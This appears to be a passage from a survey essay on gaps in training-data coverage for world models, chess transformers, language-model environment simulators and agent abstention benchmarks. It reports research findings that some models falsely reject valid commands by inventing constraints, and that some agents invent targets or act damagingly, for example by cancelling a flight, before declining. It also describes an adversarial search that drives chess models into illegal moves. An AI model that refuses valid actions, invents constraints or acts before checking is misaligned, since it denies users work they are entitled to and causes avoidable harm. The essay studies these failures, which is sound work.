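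*MEND* measures the prediction error of a frozen world model in a simple navigation task. The average latent error was 1.77 after one step, 2.37 after five and 2.83 after nine. This growth is slower than linear, but the average hides large local errors. In deep rollouts, the 20% of image patches that the paper's detector rated most suspicious contained over 80% of the total error, compared with about a third after a single step. In a maze, the predicted agent had drifted by step 17 into an area that the real agent never visited, but the decoded image still looked like an ordinary view of the maze.

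### Signals that predict failure

Hansen and Wang propose three signals that anyone can compute from the model itself, without labels or further training.

The *round-trip residual* tests whether a predicted latent ẑ survives being turned into a picture and back:

u_r = ‖ẑ – Encode(Decode(ẑ))‖

It is large when the latent does not correspond to a scene that the tokenizer can represent. *Flow instability* measures how much the model's estimate of the final latent changes during the second half of the refinement steps. *Inter-seed variance* measures how much predictions from the same history and action differ when they start from different random noise. All three rise when a lot is moving on the screen, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the average change in the latent between consecutive frames.

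Across about 9,000 held-out sequences from the 200 training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about –0.80 with rollout gain. A correlation of –1 would mean that rollout gain always fell as the signal rose, and –0.80 is strong enough for the signals to be useful as warnings of poor rollouts.

Hansen and Wang describe inter-seed variance as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but this holds only if the outcome itself is nearly certain. Even a perfect model of the wooden door would give different answers for different seeds, because a push opens the door half the time.

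### Closing the gaps with data

The easiest remedy is to change only how often training uses each recording. The 20 largest tasks contain 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest contain 0.7%, so the smallest tasks hardly appear if training draws frames at random. Hansen and Wang continued training for 30,000 steps per component while drawing evenly from all tasks, so the 20 smallest tasks made up about a tenth of the draws.

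Sampling evenly raised the average rollout gain on the 200 trained tasks by 0.88 dB over the base model, and all three warning signals fell. Some of this improvement may come from the extra training, because Hansen and Wang do not report a version that continued training with the old sampling in both components. In a fairer comparison, with the same number of steps and the same tokenizer sampling, sampling evenly for the dynamics model accounts for 0.46 dB.

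Reweighting the existing records made no useful difference to rollouts on the ten unseen tasks, with a gain of –12.5 dB compared with –12.4 dB for the base model. This is expected, since reweighting cannot add a record to an empty cell.

Hansen and Wang collected new data for those tasks. Their curiosity method simulates 32-step action sequences in the world model and chooses the one with the highest round-trip residual. It carries out the first 16 steps in the real simulator, records what happens and plans again. The recordings therefore come from places where the model seemed likely to fail. For comparison, they collected 50 trajectories per task from other sources and finetuned a copy of the model on each set, together with data from ten familiar tasks. The planning score in the table runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a program performs the tasks when it chooses actions by simulating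 them in the model.

| New data for the unseen tasks | Rollout gain (dB) | Action-shuffle ratio | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (evenly sampled model) | –12.5 | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| Taking no action | +0.7 | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.7 | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.0 | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | +2.8 | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.9 | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | +4.0 | 2.34 | 0.390 |

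Choosing actions at random, without any model, scored 0.118. Curiosity scored about 90% as high as expert or human data, without needing anyone who could already do the task.

Most of the improvement in rollouts depended on the tokenizer. When Hansen and Wang finetuned only the dynamics model on the random-action data, the gain stayed at –11.3 dB because the model still could not represent the scenes. Training the tokenizer on data from elsewhere can help. Wan 2.1, a ready-made tokenizer trained on much more video, scored 36.6 dB on the unseen tasks without finetuning, about 19 dB above the tokenizer trained on MMBench2.

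The planning scores are harder to interpret. Finetuning on random actions improved the rollouts by 15 dB but lowered the planning score from 0.276 to 0.228. Hansen and Wang suggest that random actions do not guarantee broad coverage and that planning needs accuracy mainly in the small region that leads to the goal. Another possible reason is that the planner starts its search from a policy that imitates recorded actions. If Hansen and Wang also finetuned this policy on random actions, the planner would have started from a worse policy, even with a better world model.

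The scores are also averages over only three episodes per task. On the ten familiar tasks, the combined data gave a score of 0.308, and the data from taking no action gave 0.316. This difference is probably either noise or a sign that more varied data do not always help. The difference between 0.276 and 0.325 is encouraging, but it needs a larger test.

### What the correlations show

Hansen and Wang conclude that hallucination in world models is "inherently a data coverage issue". Their correlations do not establish this, because all three signals measure the model's behavior rather than how much data it had. A model could behave erratically in a region because the data are sparse or because the dynamics there are difficult.

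They also tested how well different quantities identify the tasks the model fails. The numbers below give the probability that a quantity ranks a randomly chosen failed task above a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Quantity | Actions ignored | Rollouts divergent |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
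| Scene motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of frames per task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

Neither of the two direct measures of coverage in the table predicts failure as well as the model's own signals, which suggests that coverage may not be the whole explanation. The number of frames does little better than chance, but it is a crude measure, since a thousand nearly identical frames cover very little. Distance to the nearest neighbours is a better measure in principle and also predicts failure better, though it is far worse than scene motion at identifying divergent rollouts.

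Scene motion could also produce part of the correlation, even if the model were equally good at every task. When little moves, repeating the last frame is hard to beat, so the rollout gain tends to be low, while dividing the signals by motion makes them high. Motion alone identifies divergent tasks slightly better than the round-trip residual does. But it cannot explain the whole result, because it is clearly worse at identifying tasks with ignored actions, and flow instability still reaches 0.854 for identifying divergent tasks when it is not divided by motion.

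The most direct evidence for the role of coverage comes from maps of four tasks, where the round-trip residual is highest in places the agent or object rarely went, especially at the edges. But the maps show only positions, not which actions were taken there. Rarely visited positions may also be harder to predict for other reasons, such as being next to a wall.

### Experiments that change the data

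The finetuning results are better evidence than the correlations, because Hansen and Wang changed the data while keeping the architecture and the number of trajectories fixed. Adding records for unseen tasks greatly improved the rollouts. The data sources differ in more than coverage, though, and which one helps more depends on the test recordings. On recordings of human play, finetuning on human play improved rollouts by 5.6 dB and finetuning on expert data improved them by 3.0 dB. On expert recordings, expert data helped more, with a gain of 2.6 dB compared with 2.2 dB for human play. Coverage therefore has to be judged against the situations in which someone will use the model.

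In a similar comparison, Yin and colleagues finetuned a pretrained video model on recordings from a real robot arm, using either six hours of human demonstrations or six hours of unsupervised play by the robot. They measured how different the predicted frames looked from the real ones. Robot play reduced this difference by 18% for missed grasps, 14% for sliding objects and 14% for collisions, but by only 2% for successful grasps. This pattern fits the coverage explanation well, because demonstrations contain many successes and few failures.

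*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of coverage. It compares two training sets that each add 1,000 unfiltered attempts by a robot policy to the same 200 expert demonstrations. In one set, the attempts come from an early version of the policy, whose behaviour was more varied, and in the other they come from the final version. The world model trained on the more varied attempts had a lower error at all three prediction steps on both tasks. *From Word to World* (2025) reports a similar need for varied behaviour in language models that simulate text environments, where expert trajectories alone were insufficient once the agent's behaviour changed. *Zero-shot World Models via Search in Memory* (2025) also found lower prediction errors where coverage was higher, although this is another correlation.

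Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, offer a theorem about ignored actions. They score a model p̂ by how much its error grows when it does not know the action. For states from a distribution ρ and actions from a policy π, the score is

Î = E[ KL(p(·|s,a) ‖ p̂_π(·|s)) – KL(p(·|s,a) ‖ p̂(·|s,a)) ]

where p is the true dynamics and p̂_π is the model's prediction averaged over the policy's actions. The theorem says that

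Î ≤ I(A; S′ | S)

The right-hand side is the mutual information between action and next state, which measures how much knowing the action helps predict the outcome when the current state is known. In the proof, if p_π is the true average outcome, the score equals I(A; S′ | S) plus KL(p_π ‖ p̂_π) minus the model's average error with the action. Averaging two sets of predictions over actions cannot move them further apart, so the KL term is never larger than the average error.

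If people push the wooden door half the time and use a key the other half, it opens in 70% of attempts, and the mutual information between the action and whether the door opens is 0.10 nats. For the iron door it is zero, because everyone pushes. Nobody can use those records to show that a model has learned what different actions do to the iron door.

Both sides of the theorem's inequality use the same states and the same policy. The result is therefore narrower than Bateman and colleagues' reading of it as a limit on what any model can learn from a dataset, whatever its size. The limit is higher on a test with more varied actions, and a model that extrapolated correctly could reach it. Bateman and colleagues themselves note that built-in assumptions might allow such extrapolation.

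Their experiments support the practical advice. They trained a model of Push-T on 3,000 expert episodes plus 500 from a policy that sought out rarely visited states and transitions that reveal which action caused them. They measured recall, the share of the true pixels that a prediction recovers for the robot's tip or the block, whichever share is lower. Under an imitation policy, recall was 0.34 with the extra episodes, 0.20 without them, and 0.22 when the model was trained on 300,000 expert episodes instead.

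But 500 episodes from either of two standard exploration methods lowered recall to 0.19. Bateman and colleagues suggest that broad exploration can create "islands" of data that the model fails to connect with the rest. Their own method also had lower recall than the model with 300,000 expert episodes (0.17 versus 0.20) when the test policy pushed the block away from its target.

### Model size and structure

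These findings do not show that architecture is unimportant. Hansen and Wang did not vary the size or design of their dynamics model, and they say it remains open whether their results hold for models with billions of parameters or for real robots. Yin and colleagues extend the coverage finding to a real robot.

*World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) varied both the training data and the size of models that control a robot and generate video. A model trained on 500 hours of diverse data scored 50% on the test tasks, compared with 33% for one trained on 500 hours of repetitive data, so coverage still mattered in a much larger model. Size also mattered, since a model with 14 billion parameters scored 50% and one with 5 billion scored 21%. The smaller model was prone to visual hallucinations that led to wrong actions. Because these scores measure task success, they don't show which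 factor matters more for hallucination.

*AnyGoal* shows that similar gaps in training data can have very different effects. Its eight test tasks use only familiar states and actions but combine them in ways that are rare in the training data. To rule out perceptual errors, *AnyGoal* also tests models that receive the true positions of objects instead of images. Planning worked at least as well as on the original tasks when the agent only had to move through free space, but prediction errors often rose by a factor of 10 to 1,000 when it had to touch or move objects.

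The additive door model suggests why. In free space, a step to the left has the same effect almost everywhere, so the model can predict the result by adding separate terms for position and action. During contact, the effect depends on the combination of position and action, and the model lacks the pair term needed to represent it.

*AnyGoal* argues that covering every combination of state and action variables is neither realistic nor necessary. Suppose a state and action together consist of ten yes/no variables, which gives 1,024 combinations. If the next value of each variable depends on only three of them, only eight combinations matter for each, and a modest dataset can include them all. But the model must also learn which three variables matter, and fitting the training data does not ensure that it does.

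Coverage therefore determines which predictions the data leave unconstrained, while the architecture and training determine what the model predicts in those cases. The additive model, the lookup table and a model that ignores the action all fit the door log but make different predictions about the key and the iron door. A record of the outcome would correct all three, so more data would prevent the error, but the missing record is not the only cause.

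### What more data can do for undefined pairs

More data help with an unobserved state-action pair because someone can try the action and record the result. This is easy in Hansen and Wang's simulators, which return a next frame for any valid command. If a robot pushes against a wall, the simulator shows it standing still, so the pair can be recorded like any other. Video also shows that the door has no keyhole, which the door log does not. A model trained on video of people trying keys on other doors without keyholes might predict correctly what happens with this one.

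An undefined pair has no next frame to record. MMBench2 contains a small example. Its tasks use between 1 and 16 motor commands, and Hansen and Wang store every action as a list of 16 numbers, filling the unused places with zeros. In a task with two motors, a command to the tenth motor has no meaning. The model does not have to learn this from the video because Hansen and Wang supply a mask that marks which commands exist, much as a person identifies the structural zeros in a survey table.

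The mask would still be needed with curiosity-driven exploration. A program that seeks out uncertain pairs may try one whose action the simulator cannot carry out. The attempt then adds no frame to the training data, so the warning signal may stay high and the program may select the same pair again. Recording the failed attempt would help only if the model could represent "this action is not possible" as an outcome.

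## Invalid moves and impossible actions

The rules of chess identify every undefined pair because they determine which moves are legal in each position. A program can therefore count exactly how often a model predicts an illegal move. Researchers can also train a model on legal games alone, which, like the door log, contain no record of impossible attempts.

### Soundness in models of chess

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained small transformers to continue records of chess games. Each record is a list of moves such as e2e4, which moves a piece from square e2 to square e4. The models aren't given the board or the rules. Their vocabulary consists of the 64 squares, the four pieces a pawn can turn into, and a few markers, one of which ends the game, so they have no token for "illegal".

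Let W(s) be the set of legal continuations of a game history s, and let m(s) be the continuation that the model produces under some decoding rule. The model is sound if

m(s) ∈ W(s)

for every legal history s that has at least one legal continuation. A sound model may ignore most legal moves, as long as it never plays an illegal one. This is validity without breadth, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved to be achievable in principle. The definition covers only legal histories. It leaves open what a model should do when a user supplies an illegal move and asks what happens next, which would be the closer parallel to the key and the iron door.

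Between 2022 and 2024, several groups trained transformers on Othello or chess records and argued that the models had learned how the games work. Their evidence was the moves the models predicted and the board positions the groups could read out of the networks' internal vectors. Vafa and colleagues (2024) then argued that a transformer can predict next moves with high accuracy and still have a badly wrong model of the game, and another analysis that year described an Othello model's knowledge as fragmented.

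### Searching for an illegal reply

One illegal move is enough to show that a model is unsound, but chess has far too many possible game histories to test them all. Balogh and Jelasity wrote programs that play white against the model using only legal moves. The most effective program chooses its moves to draw an illegal reply.

This program, the "illegal move oracle", looks one move ahead. For each legal white move, it runs the model on the resulting history and finds the highest probability the model gives to any single illegal reply. It plays the white move with the greatest such probability, the model answers, and the program repeats the search. The attack succeeds when the model plays an illegal move or declares the game over while legal moves remain.

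Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 models with 86 million parameters each, one for every combination of six datasets and four objectives. Three datasets contain random legal chess games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three contain 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by the engine Stockfish, and 16 million games played by people on the website Lichess. No game is longer than 150 moves, counting both sides.

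The first objective is ordinary next-token prediction, which is maximum likelihood. The second replaces the recorded token with a uniform distribution over the squares a legal move could start from or go to. The remaining two combine each of these with the task of predicting the position of every piece.

Each attack started from 1,000 ten-move openings taken from the training games. The table shows results for four of the models trained by next-token prediction, which always played their most likely token.

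| Training games | Legal moves on new games | Rule broken against a random opponent | Rule broken against the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96.3% | 95% | 99.6% |
| Random, 2 million | 99.1% | 85% | 99.9% |
| Random, 10 million | 99.9% | 67% | 97% |
| Lichess, 16 million | 99.9% | 11% | about 39% |

None of the 24 models was sound. The usual statistic, the share of legal moves on new games, is a poor indicator of soundness. If errors were independent, a model that is right on 99.85% of moves would make 40 moves without a mistake in 94% of games, but the oracle steers games towards positions where errors are likely.

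Sampling from the four most likely tokens raised the oracle's success rate against the Lichess model from about 39% to 65%. Truncation removes only unlikely tokens, and illegal moves were often among the likely ones in these positions.

Premature endings account for about half of the oracle's successes against the model trained on 10 million random games. Some of these endings match patterns in the training data. In the Lichess set, 70% of games stop early because a player resigns, agrees to a draw or runs out of time, so maximum-likelihood training rewards a model for predicting the end while legal moves remain. Early stops in the data cannot explain all premature endings, however, because models trained on random or Stockfish games also ended games too soon, and every game in those sets runs until the rules end it.

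### Familiar openings and long games

The Lichess model looks much sounder than the others when the test openings come from its own training games. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the attack with random legal openings, and the oracle succeeded in 67% of games after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60.

Lichess players avoid most legal moves because those moves are bad. A model trained on their games learns a narrow set of plausible moves, and it can play legally for a long time if the game stays close to the way people play. A move that never appears in the training games may be illegal or it may be legal but bad, and the games don't directly indicate which.

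Many models, especially those trained on large datasets to predict every legal move, became extremely unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, although the rules of movement stay the same. A likely reason is that the GPT-2 architecture used here learns a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and training never updates the vectors for places that no training game reaches. Models with the newer Llama architecture, which uses a formula to represent places in the sequence, could still find legal moves beyond that point, particularly if they had been trained to predict every legal move.

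This makes the two main objectives hard to compare. Against a random opponent, the Lichess model trained on every legal move broke a rule in 91% of games, compared with 11% for the next-token model. But its games lasted an average of 132 moves after the opening, compared with 50. The next-token model imitates competent players, so it probably often won long before reaching positions outside the training data. The other model was not trained to prefer good moves, so its games continued into those positions.

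Balogh and Jelasity tested whether the models break the rules because they lose track of the pieces. They trained a probe, a linear classifier that reads the board from the network's final hidden state. In models that learned to predict the board alongside the next token, the probe identified practically every square correctly if the dataset was large. These models still broke the rules about as often as the others.

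In another attack, white chose moves that maximised the probe's error. In 98% of the cases where this drew an illegal move from the Lichess model trained on both tasks, the move was also illegal on the board that the probe had read out. The hidden state contained enough information to rule the move out, but the model played it anyway. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* therefore concludes that, in most of the models, the extracted board has little causal influence on the prediction.

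The next-token models isolate likelihood training better than any deployed system could, because their training records contain no illegal moves and nobody trained them afterwards to be helpful or to follow instructions. But the objective does not require illegal moves, and models trained on more games made fewer of them. The failures come from likelihood training on a finite record, with an architecture that must also make predictions for positions the record does not include. A model supplied with every legal move at each recorded position still made illegal moves, because the added moves gave no information about positions outside the record.

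### Language models as simulators

Developers also train agents in software environments that a language model simulates. Here too, code settles what should happen.

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EnvSimBench* with 400 commands from 167 small environments. The model receives the complete state before the command, the command and the code that carries it out. It must predict the reply and list every change to the state. Liu and colleagues ran the code to get the correct answers and accepted only exact matches.

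The 400 samples include 20 commands that fail, 80 that succeed without changing anything, and 300 that make one to twelve changes. The table gives the share of states that each of the seven models predicted correctly.

| Model | No change to the state | Some change | All samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 100% | 23.0% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 22.7% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100% | 22.7% | 42.0% |
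| MiniMax-M2.7 | 99% | 22.7% | 41.8% |
| GLM-5 | 100% | 21.3% | 41.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 17.3% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 10.0% | 32.5% |

A program that always predicted "no change" would score 100% in the first column and 25% overall, so near-perfect scores in that column are weak evidence of understanding. In a larger set with 100 samples for each number of changes, accuracy was 53% to 81% for one change and 1% to 6% for five. Letting the models reason before answering barely helped, and overall scores on the original samples were between 39.0% and 43.5%.

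When DeepSeek, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave the wrong state for commands with one or two changes, their reply still matched the real one exactly in 60% to 100% of cases. An agent training in such a simulator would see "success" and have no sign that the underlying state was wrong.

Part of the low score comes from tests that require values no model could predict. About a quarter of the failures with three or more changes involve a value that exists only once the code runs, such as the current time. In one test of a command that verifies a one-time password, Qwen identified all five fields that change but predicted a time 34 seconds off. The right answer for that field would have been "unknown until the code runs", but the test accepts only the recorded time.

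All seven models have also been through instruction tuning (finetuning on example requests and good responses) and reinforcement learning, so likelihood pretraining alone cannot explain their errors. One experiment in *EnvSimBench* comes closer to isolating the effect of likelihood training. Liu and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model without instruction tuning, to predict recorded replies and changes.

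One version trained only on commands that changed the state. On the 100 test commands that failed or changed nothing, it gave the correct reply 0% of the time, compared with 18% before finetuning. It still correctly predicted an unchanged state for 96% of those commands, but it wrote the kind of success message it had learned from its examples. Another version, whose 6,230 examples included 1,000 failed commands and 1,000 that changed nothing, gave the correct reply 78% of the time. The first version's results show the same suppression as "undefined" in the door model, but in a realistic setting. Adding failed and no-change commands to the training data is a simple fix, at least when someone can record failures.

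### Rejecting valid actions

Language models can also reject actions that are possible. One *EnvSimBench* command submits three wildlife observations, and the real code accepts all of them. DeepSeek rejected them as duplicates recorded within a minute, although their timestamps are more than eleven days apart. Gemini, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 rejected them for supposedly invalid latitudes, including 38.75, which is an ordinary latitude. The code contains neither constraint. Claude and MiniMax accepted the observations but recorded wrong details.

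In another case, the prompt states that a task is "in progress", and the command marks it as completed. DeepSeek replied that the task was already completed. Gemini invented an unfinished task that had to come first, and MiniMax replied that the task did not exist.

Liu and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the models' general knowledge of how software usually works overriding the code in the prompt. That seems plausible, since real programs often check for duplicates and validate coordinates. They present the mistakes as case studies and do not measure how often they occur. On the 20 commands that the code did reject, five of the seven models reproduced the exact error message at least 85% of the time, so the models did not usually invent error messages in place of the real ones.

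A false refusal of this kind is itself a hallucination, such as "The iron door has no keyhole" when the door has one. Adding an output for impossible actions therefore lets a model handle those actions correctly but also introduces a new kind of error. These errors can also be harder to notice, because an agent that treats the refusal as correct may never try the action again.

### Robots that rarely decline

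Agents can also choose impossible actions. In *SIMMER*, Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) ran cooking plans written by six language models through a rule-based kitchen simulator. At most 17% of any model's plans were free of errors such as chopping a lettuce that is still in the fridge.

An agent may also receive an instruction that it should decline. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) tested this with models that read images and text and write action plans for a robot. They paired 1,250 photographs from robotics datasets with 6,069 instructions that the robot should not act on. Some are impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup or handing over a block without touching it. Others lack information, such as "Move that over there" when nothing indicates what "that" is.

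Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained most often, on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6, a model built for planning robot actions, abstained on 16.5%, and Qwen 3.5 27B on 9.2%. Across the six models tested, the abstention rate was 41.3% when the object was not in the picture and 2.6% when the description fitted several objects.

The second figure may exaggerate the problem, because a person asked to move "the wooden block" might also pick one of several, which is often harmless. It is harder to excuse the 430 responses in which GPT 5.4 made up a target that the picture did not support. In another 188, it planned to squeeze or lift an object to learn something about it, although the robot had no sense of touch. Some of the labels may also be wrong, because Yeke and colleagues derived the instructions from scene descriptions that a vision-language model wrote.

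GPT 5.4 and its smaller versions, Mini and Nano, abstained at similar rates, and models in this family abstained less often when their reasoning effort was raised. Yeke and colleagues suggest that extra deliberation helps a model construct a workaround when it should conclude that no valid plan exists.

Changing the prompt had a far larger effect. On a subset of 1,000 instructions, adding an explicit policy on when to abstain raised the rate from 18.2% to 90.8% for Gemini Robotics and from 15.4% to 88.3% for GPT 5.4 Mini. Adding examples as well raised the rates to 93.6% and 88.6%.

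This result makes it unlikely that missing knowledge explains most of the original failures. No parameters changed, so the models may already have been able to detect many of the problems but defaulted to producing a plan. That tendency could come from pretraining on text in which instructions usually make sense, from later training that rewards completed tasks, or from the original prompt. The experiment cannot separate these causes.

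The main test also cannot show that the prompted models became better at judging instructions. Every instruction in it calls for abstention, so a robot that refused everything would score 100%. Ruling out blanket refusal requires testing valid instructions too.

### Scoring both errors

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that use software tools on 263 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair take place in the same simulated environment. One is valid, and the other has a single change to the instruction, tools or environment that gives the agent a reason not to act, such as a missing tool that the task needs or two records that contradict each other. The agent should carry out the valid task, and explicitly refuse the other or ask for clarification.

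Paired accuracy is the share of pairs in which the agent handles both tasks correctly. An agent that always acts scores zero, and so does one that always refuses. If an agent acts with probability p regardless of the task, its expected score is

p · (1 – p)

which is never more than 25%. Anything higher requires the agent to distinguish valid tasks from invalid ones.

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models at 59.5%, statistically tied with Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4%. GPT-4o, an older model, scored lowest at 33.0%, and the average was 45.7%. On average across all models, agents handled 80.6% of valid tasks correctly and 59.1% of invalid ones.

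Of the two leading models, Gemini was right on 90.5% of the valid tasks and 65.4% of the invalid ones, while Opus was right on 76.5% and 79.0%. If success on one half of a pair were unrelated to success on the other, these figures would give paired accuracies of about 59% and 60%, almost exactly what the two models scored. Being able to do a task apparently helps a model very little in recognizing that the paired task should not be done. Opus's 23.5% failure rate on valid tasks is not a rate of false refusals, since it may include tasks that Opus attempted but got wrong.

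The type of problem mattered more than whether the agent could see it before starting. Average paired accuracy was 67% when a necessary tool was missing and 28% when pieces of evidence conflicted. A missing tool is the closest match to the missing keyhole, but the agent can inspect a complete list of its tools, while the door log has no comparable list.

In 2.6% of the runs on invalid tasks, the agent declined only after doing damage, for instance by cancelling a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When the problem surfaced only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned the information the agent needed to stop. Similarly, the chess models played moves even though their hidden states contained information that could have been used to rule those moves out.

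These results are somewhat uncertain because each model attempted each task only once, a language model judged the replies, and an automated pipeline generated the tasks. However, three annotators each rated at least 94% of a sample of 100 pairs as well designed.

Newer Claude and Gemini models handled invalid tasks better than their predecessors, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families improved on valid tasks but got worse at abstaining. All of these models start from likelihood pretraining on text, so the opposite trends suggest that developers' later choices strongly affect when an agent declines. But companies change the data, model size and later training all at once, so the comparison does not show which change made the difference.

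## Planning and acting with a model that has gaps

*Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (Janner, 2023) describes planning with a world model as one of the simplest strategies for making decisions from data. The strategy is to fit a model, predict what each candidate sequence of actions would lead to, and choose the sequence with the best predicted result. If the model has gaps, this search makes them more harmful, because the planner is more likely to choose an action whose value the model overestimates.

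### Why search selects favourable errors

Suppose an agent can choose among 100 untried actions, each with a true value of 0. The model's prediction for each action has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The predictions are right on average, but the agent picks the action with the highest prediction, and the largest of 100 such errors averages 2.5. The agent therefore expects 2.5 on average and gets 0. The average disappointment is 1.5 with 10 actions and 3.9 with 10,000, so it grows as the agent considers more actions.

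The errors can also make the agent pass over a better action. If the agent has one more action that people have tried often and that is truly worth 2, the chance that at least one of the 100 untried actions looks better is 1 – 0.977¹⁰⁰, or 90%. Similar actions usually share part of their error, which weakens the effect. If the correlation between any two errors is one half, the average disappointment with 100 actions falls to 1.8.

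At the iron door, a planner using the additive model compares pushing, which opens the door 90% of the time, with using the key, which the model predicts will open it 98.8% of the time. The planner chooses the key, the only option without data. A lookup table would also be wrong about the key, predicting 50%, but this error would do no harm because the planner would push.

Researchers call this model exploitation. Janner, Li and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, compare it to searching for adversarial examples, since both look for inputs that make a learned function produce an extreme output. Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, observed it in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset to maximise reward. They trained policies for simulated robots inside a learned model with no safeguards.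 The policies improved at first, but in three of four tasks their real performance could drop quickly after a few hundred more rounds of optimisation.

### Sequence models that choose actions

A planner can restrict its search by letting the model propose the actions. Janner, Li and Levine trained a small transformer, the Trajectory Transformer, by maximum likelihood on recorded states, actions and rewards, with every number rounded to a token. It plans by beam search, which extends several sequences at once. Keeping the most likely sequences is enough to imitate the recorded behaviour. To seek reward, the planner still generates likely transitions, each with a predicted reward and an estimate of all later reward, but keeps the sequences with the highest predicted total.

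People only ever pushed the iron door, so such a model would rarely propose the key, and the 98.8% would seldom enter the comparison. Janner and colleagues argue that this preference for familiar actions makes an explicit penalty for unfamiliar ones unnecessary. On nine datasets of simulated walking robots from the D4RL benchmark, where 100 is an expert's score, the better version of their planner averaged 78.9, compared with 47.7 for plain imitation and 77.6 for conservative Q-learning (CQL), a leading method that deliberately underestimates the value of unfamiliar actions. The search still picks the candidate with the highest predicted reward, so it still selects for errors to some extent.

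Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, removed the search altogether. Their training sequences place before each state the return still to come, meaning the sum of future rewards, and the network learns to predict the action. A user then asks for a high return and the model fills in the actions. For a state s and a requested return R, a perfect model of the data would choose action a with probability

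P(a | s, R) ∝ π(a | s) · P(R | s, a)

where π is the policy that produced the data. Suppose people pushed the wooden door nine times out of ten and used the key once. A model asked for "opens" would push with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.09), or 83%, although the key works far more often. Asking for success shifts the model towards better actions, but how often people took an action counts as much as how well it worked.

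If no recorded episode reached the requested return, the formula gives 0/0, and the request is like any other unfamiliar context. The network still outputs an action. Chen and colleagues found that requesting a higher return than any in the data worked on some Atari games, so the network can extrapolate usefully, but the training loss doesn't ensure that it will.

Mazes are harder because their datasets lack complete routes from start to goal. In the comparison by Janner and colleagues, the Decision Transformer scored 0 on all four medium and large mazes, while a Trajectory Transformer scored 60 to 100 when its search used value estimates from an algorithm that can join parts of different routes.

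### Treating one's own actions as evidence

A sequence model can also become overconfident by treating its own actions as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and results, which don't show what the expert knew. When the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize. When the model has to choose, it picks a box at random and adds the choice to its context. It then predicts a prize with certainty, because every recorded choice led to one, even though the true chance is 50%.

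The prediction is correct for the expert's choices, so more records of the expert would not help. The error lies in how the model updates its beliefs about the hidden fact θ, here the location of the prize, after an action a and an outcome o. A model that treats the action as an observation computes

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

For an action that the model chose without knowing θ, the middle factor should be absent:

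P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks an intervention, an action that carries no information about its hidden causes.

Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays 75% of the time and the others 25%. A noisy expert picks the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Before the model acts, every machine has a 20% chance of being the best. If the model picks machine 3 and treats that choice as evidence, the chance that machine 3 is the best rises to 60% before any result. If the machine then pays nothing, the chance falls only to 33%, still above the initial 20%. The correct figure is 8%.

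The mistake reinforces itself because each choice of machine 3 multiplies the odds favoring it over any other machine by 6, while each failure divides them by only 3. Even an unbroken run of failures therefore doubles the odds with every attempt. In two of the three printed runs, the model that learned from its own choices settled mostly on a wrong machine. All three runs with the corrected formula settled mostly on the best one.

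A language model would make the same error with the key and the iron door. In ordinary text, someone who puts a key into a door has usually seen a keyhole. If the model writes that she put the key into the iron door, it then treats its own sentence as evidence of a keyhole, and is likely to continue with the lock turning. Ortega and colleagues point out that asking a model for a high return has a similar flaw, because the model treats the request as evidence that hidden circumstances are favourable.

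Their remedy is to let the model act during training and have an expert show what they would have done at each step. A fixed log cannot in general provide this, because its outcomes follow from the expert's actions, not the model's. They left learning from a fixed log as an open problem. The effect should be negligible when observations reveal the hidden fact, as a clear photograph of the door would. Their analysis concerns imitation of an expert. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for what its own actions achieve, which may teach it to rely less on those actions as evidence.

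### A model with an "unknown" outcome

MOReL, a method from Kidambi and colleagues, sorts state-action pairs into known and unknown. During planning, known pairs behave as the learned model predicts, and unknown pairs always lead to HALT, an extra state that never appears in the data. The agent can never leave HALT and receives a penalty of κ at every step there.

To find the unknown pairs, they trained four small networks by maximum likelihood on the same data, with different starting weights and a different order of examples. Each network f_i predicts the next state, and the largest disagreement between any two is

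disc(s, a) = max_{i,j} ‖f_i(s, a) – f_j(s, a)‖

A pair counts as unknown if this exceeds a threshold the engineer chooses. This separate rule decides when HALT applies, so HALT has no logit for training to suppress, unlike the "undefined" output in the door model.

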